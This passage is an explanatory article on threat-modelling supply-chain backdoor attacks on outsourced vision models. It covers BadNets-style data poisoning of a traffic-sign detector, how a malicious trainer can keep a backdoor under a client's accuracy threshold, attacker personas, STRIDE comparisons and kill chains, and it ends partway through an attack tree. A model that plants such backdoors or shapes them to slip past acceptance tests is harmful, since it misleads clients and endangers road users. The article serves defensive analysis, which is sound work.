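# Attacker personas and timelines in threat-modelling supply-chain attacks on computer vision systems

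## Outsourced training, backdoors and the idea of a threat model

A supply-chain attack on a computer vision system is tampering that happens before the system reaches its users. Vision systems interpret images for tasks such as reading road signs from a moving car or identifying a mushroom in a phone photograph. Each one relies on a model, a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted using labelled example images. This adjustment is called training, and many organisations outsource it. They hire a contractor, rent a cloud service, or download and adapt a model that a stranger has already trained.

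An organisation that receives such a model (the client) has reason to ask who could have altered it before delivery. According to the documentation of TrojAI, a software toolkit for research on tampered models, a vendor or model repository may be malicious, compromised or incompetent, or someone may modify the finished model in storage or in transit to the client.

### Classifiers, detectors and their scores

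An image classifier assigns a whole image one class label, such as "stop sign", from a fixed list. It computes a probability for every class on the list and returns the most probable one. An object detector handles images that contain several objects, or objects in unknown places. For each object, it returns a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class label and a confidence score.

Detectors need more than one score because they can both report objects that are not there and miss objects that are. Suppose a set of test photographs contains four death cap mushrooms, and a detector draws five boxes labelled "death cap". Under the common "0.5" rule, a box counts as right if the area it shares with the box a human drew around the same mushroom is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Say three of the five boxes are right. Precision, the share of detections that are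 right, is 3/5 or 0.60. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, is 3/4 or 0.75.

Both figures depend on the confidence level at which the detector starts to report. Average precision doesn't depend on choosing one level. If the five boxes, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, precision is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth death cap, which counts as zero. The mean of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0 is about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over all classes, so if the same detector scores 0.89 on its only other species, its mAP is 0.79.

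An average of this kind can hide a weak class. In *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models*, Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna (2026) trained a backdoor-free detector on five kinds of mushroom. Its mAP was 0.951, but its recall for death caps was 0.815, meaning it missed nearly one in five.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a patch of pixels or a physical object such as a sticker, and the wrong label it produces is called the target class. In one of TrojAI's demonstrations, a detector identifies people correctly but labels a person with the trigger pattern on them as a teddy bear. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, because odd results on test images would make the client suspicious. It is also most useful to an attacker who can put it in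 front of the camera at will, or at least predict when it will be there.

Attackers usually create a backdoor by poisoning, which means changing training images or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. They add images that contain the trigger and label them with the target class, and the model learns the association. Some poisoning has no trigger and makes the model worse overall instead of creating a backdoor. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, that ordinary performance monitoring tends to catch this kind. An attacker who holds the finished model can also create a backdoor without any poisoned images, by editing the model's weights directly.

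An adversarial example can cause the same kind of error as a backdoor, but in an honestly trained model. The attacker alters only the input, often imperceptibly. Researchers had already searched for stickers that make an untampered network misread a stop sign, but these stickers work only if they exploit a weakness the network already has. A malicious trainer can choose the sticker first and then train the network to respond to it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), whose *BadNets* introduced backdoor poisoning, add that a defence against adversarial examples would probably not remove backdoors, because neural networks are designed to treat inputs with particular properties differently.

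The distinction affects who the attacker could be. Anyone who can put something in the camera's view can try an adversarial example, but planting a backdoor requires access to the data, the training or the stored model before the client starts using it.

### The client, the trainer and the threshold a*

When Gu and colleagues wrote, training a large network took weeks on many graphics processors, and few businesses owned that much hardware. Two days before a major conference deadline in 2017, the hourly price of a 16-processor machine at Amazon reached $144, the highest the system allowed. In their setting, a client who wants a network for some task therefore hands the training to a second party, the trainer.

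The client starts with an architecture, which fixes the number of layers, their sizes and the functions that connect them, and with a set of training data. The client sends the trainer a description of the architecture; in the cloud version of the arrangement the training data goes along too. The trainer returns parameters, written Θ′, which are the numbers that fill the architecture in. The client does not fully trust the trainer and has kept back a set of labelled images, D, that the trainer never receives. The client then accepts the model if

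A(Θ′, D) ≥ a*

where A is the accuracy of the network with the returned parameters on the held-out images, and a* is the agreed target. The figure for a* may come from the client's knowledge of the field, from a simpler model that the client has trained in-house, or from the contract.

A malicious trainer wants parameters that meet two conditions. The network's accuracy on D must reach a* so that it passes the test, even though the trainer cannot see D. And for every image that contains the trigger, the network must give a different answer from the one an honestly trained network would give. The trainer may do anything to the training process, including adding data, changing the settings of the learning algorithm or writing parameters by hand, but cannot change the architecture. The client would immediately notice if the trainer added a separate network to detect the trigger, so the backdoor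 has to fit inside the parameters of the client's own design.

If no image in D contains the trigger, the model's answers to triggered images don't affect A. Raising a* from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore makes the test of ordinary performance stricter but still doesn't test for the backdoor. The acceptance rule can catch a backdoor only indirectly, if adding it to the network lowers accuracy on clean data, meaning images without the trigger. Experiments are needed to measure the size of any drop.

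### What the 2017 experiments found

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, which a network without a backdoor classified correctly 99.5% of the time. They used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In the worst case, the backdoor failed on 0.09% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images barely changed. A training set in which a tenth of the images were poisoned was enough. Someone who looked through the data might well notice so many altered images, but in this setting the client can't see what data the trainer used.

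The better-known experiment used a detector called Faster R-CNN and 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed-limit and warning signs). The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The aim was to make the detector label stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the attack success rate (the share of triggered stop signs that the detector labelled as speed-limit signs).

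| Detector | All signs, clean | Speed-limit signs, clean | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Backdoor, yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Backdoor, bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Backdoor, flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the effect can carry over from edited images to real objects, but not how often it does.

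Gu and colleagues describe the backdoored versions' averages on clean images as comparable to the honest detector's and conclude that these versions would pass validation. This is mostly fair, but the result depends on the target, a*. With a target of 87, all three pass. With a target of 90, which the honest detector only just reaches, the flower version passes and the other two fail. In their introduction, Gu and colleagues give a loss of less than one per cent on clean images. This holds for the yellow square and the flower but not for the bomb, where the average fell by 2.9 points.

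The speed-limit figures are more likely to expose the attack. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class the attacker wanted stop signs to be mistaken for, fell in every version, by 12 points in the worst. A client with per-class figures and a clean model to compare them with would have had reason to ask questions. But most clients who outsource training have no clean model, and accuracy on one class can drop for many innocent reasons.

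Another test covered transfer learning, in which a client downloads a finished model and retrains part of it for a related task. The client kept the early layers of the backdoored US model, which extract visual features, and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish signs. Retraining only partly removed the backdoor. The Swedish model scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model retrained from one without a backdoor. When the trigger stickers were present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the comparison model's fell only to 70.2%.

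The larger drop given in the abstract, 25%, comes from a variant in which the attacker amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger before publishing the model. In that variant, accuracy was 45.1% on triggered images and fell to 68.3% on clean ones. The attacker could therefore strengthen the effect, but doing so also lowered the accuracy the client would measure when testing the model. The surviving backdoor was also cruder than the original, because it lowered the Swedish model's accuracy on triggered images without steering it to a particular wrong answer.

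These numbers are dated, because the detector is an old design with only three classes, and both attacks and defences have developed a good deal since. Vassilev and colleagues list later backdoors that researchers built to survive retraining, and others that use sunglasses or earrings as triggers. The setting is still in use. Dridi and colleagues, writing in 2026 about a much newer detector, still have the client check accuracy on held-out images against a target a*.

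### Goal, knowledge and capability

In general use, a threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Machine-learning researchers usually work with a narrower version, which *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) sets out under three headings.

The goal covers the kind of damage (to the system's correctness, its availability or the privacy of its data), whether the attacker cares about particular inputs or any input, and whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. Knowledge covers the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A "white-box" attacker knows all four, a "gray-box" attacker knows some, and a "black-box" attacker knows little beyond what the system is for and how it answers queries. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey that applies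 the scheme to poisoning, adds knowledge of the test samples, which some attacks require. Capability covers whether the attacker can influence training or only the inputs to the trained model, and what limits apply to the changes.

Biggio and Roli use this form because they want a description exact enough to turn into an optimisation problem, so that a designer can work out the strongest attack such an attacker could make and simulate it before deploying the system. The three headings serve that purpose well. In the traffic-sign case, they describe an attacker who wants the model to classify stop signs with a certain sticker as speed-limit signs, who knows everything about the model because he made it, and who controls the training completely.

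The scheme specifies that the attacker controls the training data, but not who the attacker is or how they gained that control. That same detector could have come from the contractor's lead developer, a bribed junior annotator who can write to the label files, or an outsider who has stolen the password to the contractor's cloud account. All three may have the same goal, and each can poison the same training set. But a client would guard against the first by vetting the contractor, the second by having another person check the labels, and the third by insisting on proper account security.

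The NIST taxonomy is the current reference for these terms, and it has the same gap. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by learning stage and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They list six separate capabilities, including control of training data, test data and source code. They note that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that needs control of both training and test data. Someone therefore has to train the model and someone has to stick the note on the sign, but the taxonomy doesn't specify whether this is one person or two, or how the second would learn what the trigger is.

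Vassilev and colleagues also judge poisoning hard to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs control over training. This is a sound point about outsiders, but a hired trainer already has that control by contract. The doubt is then whether the trainer would have a motive and expect to get away with it. The real cases they list are little help here, because they involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service that kept learning from material the public sent in, not a trainer working for a client.

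Time is also missing. A stage of learning is a phase rather than a date, so it cannot show what the client knew when a given step took place. *Security Matters* (2018), another survey, does include the steps an attacker would follow in the threat model, but the dimensions it uses to sort attacks, such as influence on training and specificity of the goal, do not put those steps in order. Security engineers outside machine learning have also long drawn up profiles of likely attackers.

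Dridi and colleagues bring personas and timelines into the study of backdoors. Personas are fictional people who represent the types of participant in a project, each with motives and a role. A timeline is a dated sequence of steps from the start of the project to the harm. In their scenario, the attacker is the lead developer of the outsourced team. The developer and the client's manager discuss the accuracy target in January 2024, and the client receives the finished model for testing in June. The developer therefore knows the target about five months before testing and can work out how much clean accuracy the model could lose to the backdoor and still pass. The inequality with a* is the same whether the client reveals the target in January or withholds it until June.

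## How attacker personas are built and how well they find threats

Product designers used personas long before Dridi and colleagues applied them to backdoors. The software designer Alan Cooper introduced them in the late 1990s because programmers who build for "the user" tend to redefine that user to suit whatever they have already decided to build. He proposed designing for one fictional person with fixed goals and habits. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) gives the example of Thomas, a 76-year-old retired accountant who enjoys technology as long as it doesn't get in his way. Designers can ask whether Thomas would understand a particular screen, and when they disagree, they can use what they know about him to argue their case.

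Designers can base a persona like Thomas on interviews with real retired people. They can't observe attackers at work in the same way, and early proposals for attacker personas were speculative. But without a particular attacker in mind, people may analyse threats only briefly and write generic security requirements. *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?* (Cleland-Huang, 2014) gives the example of a system that collects health and financial data, where the need for protection seems so obvious that many people do this.

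### Building an attacker from court records

In *Here's Johnny*, Atzeni, Cameroni and colleagues (2011) developed a way to base attacker personas on evidence while helping to design webinos, an EU-funded platform for running web applications across phones, computers, televisions and cars. They worried that designers who know little about attackers fall back on stereotypes. A team that imagines a super-hacker, for instance, may add defences out of proportion to its system's risks. Published ratings of how likely an attack is don't solve this, because likelihood depends on the attacker. Someone may lack the skill to carry out an attack that a catalogue rates as highly likely, or have the skill but no interest in the system.

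Their method has five stages, the first of which is choosing sources. For webinos, the researchers used online records of judgments, pleas and sentences, a public list of attacker types from OWASP (a software-security organisation), and anecdotes from the project's security experts.

Next, they went through the sources sentence by sentence and extracted short claims about attackers, which they called factoids. Each persona drew on 20 to 50 factoids. The persona they describe most fully, Irwin, is a professional software developer who steals intellectual property, and he has 23. One source reported that a professor remembered a man as one of his brightest students, ambitious, driven and an excellent competitive ballroom dancer. The factoid for Irwin kept the claim that he was a bright student, ambitious and driven, but left out the dancing.

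In the third stage, clustering, two or three people write each factoid on a sticky note and move the notes around a whiteboard until they settle into groups of similar factoids. Notes that fit nowhere go into a group marked "Unknown". Irwin's 23 factoids ended up in 10 clusters, including how far he respects agreements and contracts, how much he can learn about the organisation's security, and how far he can exploit his colleagues' carelessness.

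The analysts then turn each cluster into a characteristic and argue for it using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme. For example, "Irwin does not respect contracts" is a claim, and the factoids in the cluster are its grounds. The warrant is the rule that connects the grounds to the claim, and the backing is the reason to trust that rule. A rebuttal is anything that counts against the claim. The analysts add a qualifier such as "always" or "presumably" to show how confident they are, given the quality of the sources and how often the pattern occurs.

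The writer drafts the narrative only in the last stage, and may make it engaging but has to stay within the characteristics. Because the narrative comes last, a reader who doubts a sentence about Irwin can trace it back to a claim, then to a factoid and finally to a source, which isn't possible with a persona that starts as a story.

The evidence behind a persona can still be thin. With 23 factoids grouped into ten clusters, a typical characteristic rests on only a few of them. The choice of sources also limits which attackers appear. Atzeni and colleagues left out professional hackers working for governments or organised crime, whom they considered rare but possibly very dangerous, because accurate information about them is not generally available. This was consistent with their aim, but it means the personas do not cover the most capable attackers.

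Court records have a related bias, because they cover only people who got caught. A trainer who plants a backdoor needs it to go unnoticed, so one who succeeds leaves no judgment or sentence to study. Even so, the webinos set comes fairly close to the outsourced-training problem. Its six personas include a third-party maintenance operator with physical access to devices, a former employee whose access nobody has revoked, and Irwin, who abuses a legitimate position as a developer.

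The researchers tried out the personas in a two-day workshop with mobile developers, security specialists and usability experts. Participants first questioned the personas and used the argument diagrams to settle doubts. One of the security specialists then led a session on attack trees, diagrams with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. For one step, the group discussed how Irwin might exploit the trust between colleagues to trick a user into installing a web application.

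Atzeni and colleagues report that every participant finished the workshop with a clear idea of the attackers' motives and capabilities. They did not run a comparison group without personas, so the workshop is evidence that people can use personas in an analysis, but not that personas help them find more threats.

### Persona non grata

Persona non grata (PnG) is a quicker method from DePaul University in Chicago. An analyst imagines an unwelcome user of the system and answers four questions about them:

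- **Motivation:** does the person want money, revenge, recognition or amusement?
- **Goals:** what does the person want to do, and how do they plan to get away with it?
- **Skills:** what can the person do, and what else do they have, such as access to infrastructure or useful contacts?
- **Misuse cases:** in what ways could the person use the system to reach the goals?

Mead illustrates the answers with "Mike", whom she modelled on Vitek Boden. A court convicted Boden of causing sewage releases in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, in 2000. Mike once worked for a contractor that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority. He left, applied unsuccessfully for a job with the authority, and now wants to get even with both. His goals are to leak raw sewage into parks and rivers, to make the leaks look like malfunctions, and to turn the public against the contractor and the authority.

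Mike knows the control computers, software and radio protocols thoroughly and has access to specialised equipment. In his misuse cases, he steals a control computer and radio gear from his former employer and uses them to imitate a control station. He then switches off alarms at the pumping stations and orders the stations to release sewage.

Mike's second goal, making his work look like a fault, is probably the most useful part of the example. An operator who knows about it has a reason to treat a run of unexplained faults as a possible attack. So does a client whose vision system makes an odd mistake, since a backdoor's errors can look like the ordinary errors of an imperfect model. But Mead created Mike after the event, so although the example shows what a complete persona contains, a team in 1999 might not have thought of him.

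*Threat Modeling*, a summary of twelve methods by Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018), describes persona non grata as easy to adopt but rarely used or researched. It is easy to adopt partly because an analyst can answer all four questions from imagination. Atzeni's method takes much longer because someone has to find the evidence first.

### A lead developer in seven fields

Mead's employer, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), is a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense. Its researchers later combined persona non grata with Security Cards, a 42-card brainstorming deck from the University of Washington. The cards cover human impact (9) and the adversary's motivations (13), resources (11) and methods (9). Several topics suit a malicious trainer well, including "inside knowledge", "inside capabilities", "indirect attack" and "attack cover-up".

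*The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* (2018), a post by the institute's staff, describes the steps of the combined method. The participants include people who use or buy the system, people who build it, and security experts. They agree on the system's purpose and what needs protecting, sort the cards by relevance and risk, and brainstorm about who might attack, why and how. They then discard attackers who seem unlikely or who have no realistic way to attack, and write misuse cases for the rest. They record each remaining threat in seven fields and can then do a formal risk assessment.

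The discarding step needs care when training is outsourced. A client that has chosen its contractor carefully may well consider a malicious lead developer unlikely and discard this persona before anyone has examined what such a developer could do. Mead recommends testing the step by comparing the discarded entries with a reference list of real threats.

The table below fills in the seven fields for Ruth, a hypothetical persona. She is the lead developer at an outside firm that a client has hired to train the kind of traffic-sign detector that Gu and colleagues attacked. The third column, which is not part of the hybrid method, gives the basis for each entry.

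| Field | Entry for Ruth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Lead developer at the training firm | Assumption. The job gives her access, but that doesn't make her a likely attacker |
| Purpose | To embarrass the client, which has refused to pay for months of extra work | Assumption, borrowed loosely from Mike's grievance |
| Target | The client's detector and the people on the road who depend on it | Follows from the contract and the product |
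| Action | Poison part of the training set so that the detector reads a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign | Evidence that it works, from Gu and colleagues. Assumption that none of Ruth's colleagues notices |
| Result | The detector passes the acceptance test and later misreads stop signs that carry the square | Evidence on edited images, from the same experiment. Assumption that the accuracy target is 89% or lower |
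| Impact | High | Assumption. It depends on whether the car also uses maps or other sensors, and on the driver |
| Threat type | Tampering | Follows from the definition of the category |

Most of the evidence is in the action and result rows, which a technical threat model of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability would cover anyway. The persona adds Ruth herself and her grievance, both of which are guesses.

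Changing these guesses one at a time shows which matter more. If Ruth acts for a bribe rather than out of resentment, she still poisons the same images with the same access. A client would protect itself in nearly the same way, although a bribe points to an accomplice who might place the stickers. Making Ruth a junior annotator instead of a lead developer changes much more, because a lead developer may choose who checks the labels and an annotator doesn't.

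The assumption about her colleagues therefore deserves the most scrutiny, and Toulmin's scheme is a good way to write it out. The claim is that Ruth can presumably poison the data without a colleague noticing. The grounds are that she can change the training files and assigns the reviews. The warrant is that people seldom challenge changes made by the person who assigns their work. A rebuttal would be that the firm logs every change and lets an outsider sample the log. Writing the assumption out this way gives the client questions to ask the firm before signing a contract.

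Ruth's skills and access also have no field of their own among the seven, so they have to go under "action". There is no field for dates either.

### What the comparisons found

The obvious rival to personas is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999 and Microsoft adopted. The name stands for six kinds of threat:

- spoofing (pretending to be someone else)
- tampering (altering data or software)
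- repudiation (denying an action)
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have)

Analysts draw a diagram of how data flows through the system and go through the list for each part of it.

The two approaches lead analysts to different threats. In a STRIDE diagram of outsourced training, the trainer might be a box outside the client's system, with an arrow for the delivered model. An analyst who applies "tampering" to the arrow will think of someone altering the file in transit, and must take a further step to suspect that the trainer altered it before sending it. An analyst who starts with Ruth suspects the trainer from the outset, but might never consider tampering in transit.

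The SEI compared STRIDE, Security Cards and persona non grata in 2016. Its main account is *Cyber Threat Modeling* (2016), a blog post that Mead co-wrote. DePaul University, the University of Washington and the University of Utah taught the methods to more than 250 people, from beginners to working professionals. The participants worked in teams on two systems, a drone and an IT system for aircraft maintenance data. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned a second method and applied it to the other. The researchers compared the threats the teams found with those that experts had found, and counted the types detected, the types missed and the false positives.

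Mead's slides compare results from 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using Security Cards and 17 using persona non grata. The STRIDE teams reported few false positives, but their results varied widely and seemed to depend on who was in the team. The Security Cards teams together found almost every type of threat, but each team found only some of the types, which differed from team to team, and they reported many false positives. The persona non grata teams reported few false positives and were the most consistent, but they kept finding the same limited subset of threat types. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats.

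Consistency between teams can limit how many threats they find when they pool their work. Suppose a system has ten valid threats. If every team using one method finds the same three, five teams together still find three. If each team using another method finds a random four, the chance that all five miss a given threat is about 8% (0.6^5), so together they should find about nine. Persona non grata behaved somewhat like the first method and Security Cards somewhat like the second, although pooling also combines every team's false positives. A client with a single team and little time may still prefer the more predictable method, as long as the client knows which threats it tends to miss.

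The study has several limitations. The 2016 post and its 2018 successor compare the methods in words, without a score for each, so readers can't tell from them how large the differences were. Two of the universities that taught the methods had also developed one of them. The researchers stressed that this was a single study and wanted it replicated before making strong claims.

The count of false positives is also questionable because it depended on the experts' list, and Mead acknowledges that items outside the list may be mistakes or just unusual. The comparison took place the year before *BadNets* appeared. If a team had then suggested that a contractor might hide a trigger in a drone's vision software, the researchers might well have counted the idea as a false positive.

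In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 final-year master's students in computer science apply STRIDE. They measured how many valid threats the students produced per hour, how many of the reported threats were wrong and how many real threats the students missed. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues summarise the results as a moderately low rate of false positives and a moderately high rate of misses. The false-positive result matches what the SEI saw. The misses show that narrow coverage can be a problem for checklists as well as personas.

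Much of this evidence comes from classrooms. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), a plan for further controlled experiments, again proposed master's students as subjects. Students who have just learned a method and have never seen the system are poor stand-ins for a procurement team that has worked with a supplier for years. It isn't clear which group would do better. The team knows far more about how the work is done, but it may trust the supplier too much to imagine an attack.

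#### Pooling personas from a crowd

One way to catch threats that a single team might miss is to merge many teams' personas. Mead, Spears and colleagues tried this in *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (2017). By Mead's account, 108 students from an undergraduate and a graduate course in information security worked in teams of three or four (roughly 27 to 36 teams) to write personae non gratae for a system of rescue drones. The paper's abstract mentions only undergraduates.

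The researchers then merged the results with the help of machine learning. They looked for terms specific to drones, identified the targets, diagrammed the ways to attack each target, combined the separate threats into new personas and checked for duplicates. Some of the raw entries were unusable because they weren't security threats or combined several misuse cases.

One of the diagrams shows the swarm's leading drone surrounded by five attackers: an angry and vengeful engineer, a greedy and bored pilot, a deceitful character who follows drones, a world-famous hacker in search of recognition and an angry activist. The threats include taking control of the drone, intercepting its communications and disabling it so that the rest abandon the mission. Each persona amounts to a role and one or two traits, and all of them target the same drone, so adding more personas doesn't necessarily reveal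 more kinds of attack.

Mead notes that this proof-of-concept study covered one case, used a crowd of students who were not necessarily IT professionals, and included no quantitative evaluation of the merged example. It shows that merging personas is feasible, but whether merged personas cover more of the valid threats than Security Cards or a plain checklist remains untested.

#### The record of the hybrid method

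The hybrid method was meant to combine the breadth of Security Cards with the consistency of persona non grata. Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2017), in *Security Engineering*, describe its development as part of a US defence project, with a planned test on an emulated weapon system. Its developers applied it to one of their own small drone examples and then to a medium-sized real project, where they adapted it to the managers' interests. Mead (2021), in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, reports that this trial supported no general conclusions.

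Later summaries can make the evidence for the hybrid method look stronger than it is. In *Threat Modeling: Evaluation and Recommendations*, Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018) mark the method "yes" for consistent results in a table, but their text calls the study of it inconclusive. They also say that no comprehensive study covers all twelve methods they rate and that they can only speculate about how effective each one is. For complex physical systems, they recommend a different combination of methods, plus separate analyses of the supply chain and of insiders. The hybrid method's fields are a sensible way to write down a threat, but no measurements so far show that it finds more threats than the methods it combines.

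### Objections to starting from the attacker

Organisations disagree about whether it helps to model attackers at all. *Cyber Threat Modeling* reports this disagreement among the organisations in a threat-modelling working group that the SEI coordinated for the US Department of Defense.

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, is a prominent sceptic of attacker personas. He advises most software teams to start from the software they are building. In his view, a description of an attacker gives engineers too little structure to work out what that attacker could do. Engineers also tend to project their own outlook onto the attacker, so they rule out things they would not do themselves.

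Other critics argue that personas can lead a team to focus on the wrong threats. A team working on a national-security system may picture a foreign state and look for a sophisticated attack, but a foreign state may first get in through a much simpler one and build up from there. The same risk applies to outsourced training. A client that pictures a spy inside the training firm might look hard for subtle changes to the model and never check whether the firm's cloud account has a strong password.

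Both criticisms fit the SEI's results. If people draw on the same few stock attackers, their teams should agree with one another and miss the same things, which is roughly what the persona non grata teams did. The study doesn't prove that stereotypes were the cause, though, because the teams may have remembered the same examples from class.

Atzeni tries to avoid stereotypes by building attacker personas from documented cases, since these personas should contain less of their author's imagination. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it by comparing grounded personas with invented ones on the same system. When the documented cases are all convictions, the method also introduces a new bias towards attackers who were caught.

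It is more practical to choose the roles before writing the characters. Mead (2017), in *Advanced Threat Modeling (ATM)*, uses electronic voting as a teaching example and lists the possible adversaries by their position. They include voters, election officials, the voting-machine manufacturer's engineers and maintenance staff, the makers of the machine's hardware and add-on software, and the makers of the compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run. Leaving out personalities improves the list because the analyst has to consider every position in the supply chain before deciding who seems sinister. For a vision model, the equivalent list would include everyone who can change the images, labels, training code or stored parameters. Analysts can then write personas for the few positions where motive or working habits would affect the defence.

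Personas may also be better at persuading people than at discovering threats. Atzeni and colleagues observed that the personas made the attack trees more believable to workshop participants from outside security. Someone who signs off a contract may dismiss "tampering by an external entity" but immediately see why an unpaid lead developer is a problem. This is useful, but a vivid story can also make an unlikely attack seem probable, and a persona includes no estimate of how common such people are.

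Some practitioners have begun to model the defenders too. *From Persona Non Grata to Persona Imperitus* (Schooley and San Nicolas-Rocca, 2025) combines attacker personas with research on ordinary users, and its findings suggest that this makes threat assessment more comprehensive. In *Making Threat Modeling Human*, the design organisation Superbloom describes using personae non gratae and "disaster games" to test a prototype of Bitpart, a secure communications platform for journalists and activists. One lesson was to allow for stress and burnout among the people who run the system. In outsourced training, the defender to model would be the client's tester, who may have a launch date to meet and no time to investigate a slightly low score for one class.

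### Machine-written personas and vision systems

A language model can answer the four persona non grata questions in seconds, so analysts may be tempted to skip the research. Most evidence about personas written by language models comes from descriptions of ordinary people, not attackers. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky found in *Marked Personas* (2023) that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 put more racial stereotypes into descriptions of people than human writers did when given the same prompts. Those models are old now, but the finding is still a reason for caution because an attacker persona combines a person's background with an accusation. If a model links a nationality to espionage, its persona could lead a client to suspect the wrong contractor.

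Machine-written personas also weaken the most important part of Atzeni's method, the factoids that support each persona. A fluent paragraph about a resentful developer has no factoids behind it unless someone supplies them, and a model may invent a source when asked for one. An analyst could reduce the problem by giving the model the court records and checking every extracted claim against them. Asking one model for twenty personas is also unlikely to match asking twenty teams, because the model's answers will tend to resemble one another. None of the comparisons above tested machine-written attackers. The 2017 crowd study used machine learning only to help merge personas that students had written.

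There seems to be no published experiment that measures how well personas of any kind help people find threats to a vision system. The SEI's test systems included drones, but the attacks in its published examples concern control and communications, not image recognition. In a 2021 talk, Mead still listed applying the hybrid method to machine-learning systems as an idea for future research. The talk also describes a student project on vision models, a website where users could upload a model and measure its resistance to adversarial examples. The students distinguished attackers by capability and did not use personas. Dridi and colleagues built a scenario around personas and a vision model, but they wrote it to explain an attack they had already designed. A test of the method would have to withhold the attack, give one group personas and another group a different method, and count how many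 people in each group think of the trainer.

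## How an attack timeline is built and what it can mislead about

The seven fields that describe Ruth, the lead developer with a grievance, record that she poisons the training set and that the detector later misreads stop signs. They don't record how many weeks separate the two events or what the client was doing in between. Security analysts put the steps of an attack in time order because every step needs some kind of access, most leave a trace, and each gives somebody a chance to intervene. The access, the traces and the chances to intervene all change as a project goes on. For example, Ruth can't edit the label files until the client has sent the images, and a log of her edits is useful only while her firm keeps it.

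### The intrusion kill chain

The best-known way of dividing an attack into steps is the "kill chain", developed at the US defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) divided a break-in to a company's network into seven phases. The term comes from military doctrine, where it means the process of finding, tracking and striking a target.

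1. **Reconnaissance:** the intruder picks targets and researches them, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. **Weaponisation:** the intruder hides a remote-access program in an ordinary-looking file, together with code that exploits a software flaw.
3. **Delivery:** the file reaches the target, usually by email, website or USB stick.
4. **Exploitation:** someone opens the file and the hidden code runs.
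5. **Installation:** the remote-access program installs itself.
6. **Command and control:** the program contacts the intruder's server and waits for instructions.
7. **Actions on objectives:** the intruder does what they came for, which is usually to copy data.

For each phase, defenders list what they could do to detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy the attack. At the exploitation phase, monitoring software on the computer can detect the malicious code, and installing the latest security updates can deny the attack by fixing the flaw it exploits. Empty cells in the resulting grid show where the company has no defence.

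Hutchins and colleagues conclude from the sequence that one effective block stops an attempt, because an intruder has to get through every phase. They also conclude that defenders who find an intruder in a late phase can assume the earlier phases succeeded, and should reconstruct those phases to block the next attempt sooner.

In one example, Lockheed Martin received three malicious emails in March 2009. The first, on 3 March, was disguised as a message from an aeronautics institute and carried a malicious PDF. A similar one followed the next day. The email of 23 March looked quite different, with a new sender, the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft and Lockheed Martin. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and fixed it on 12 May. The defenders still blocked the email because the intruder had reused an internet address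 from 4 March and the same remote-access program as in both earlier attempts.

This is a company's account of its own success against one intruder, so it doesn't show how often the approach works. The approach also depends on repeated attempts, and a trainer who plants one backdoor for one client leaves no earlier attempts to learn from.

The phases fit outsourced training badly. Hutchins and colleagues define an intrusion as breaching a trusted boundary, but Ruth doesn't have to breach one because the client requests the model and installs it. She doesn't need a command channel either, since the sticker on the sign triggers the attack. Working backward from an observed event to earlier phases is also less reliable, because a misread stop sign may be an ordinary mistake, whereas a malicious attachment proves that someone is attacking.

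Asking what the defender could do at each phase is still useful. MITRE (2012), a US non-profit research organisation, splits the attack chain at exploitation. From then on, defenders are responding to an incident and protecting their most critical assets. In a training attack, the equivalent point is the day the client starts using the model.

### Attack trees

An attack tree shows many routes to the attacker's goal, while the kill chain follows only one. The tree's branches list the conditions for reaching the goal. The attacker needs to meet any one of the conditions at an OR point, but all of them at an AND point. Engineers at Bell Laboratories described a forerunner in 1982, and the security specialist Bruce Schneier made attack trees popular in 1999. Participants in the webinos workshop used them to explore what Irwin might do.

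A small tree for the traffic-sign detector might look like this:

- **Goal:** the detector misreads a stop sign that has a yellow square on it (AND)
  - The detector in use contains the backdoor (OR)
    - The lead developer poisons the training set
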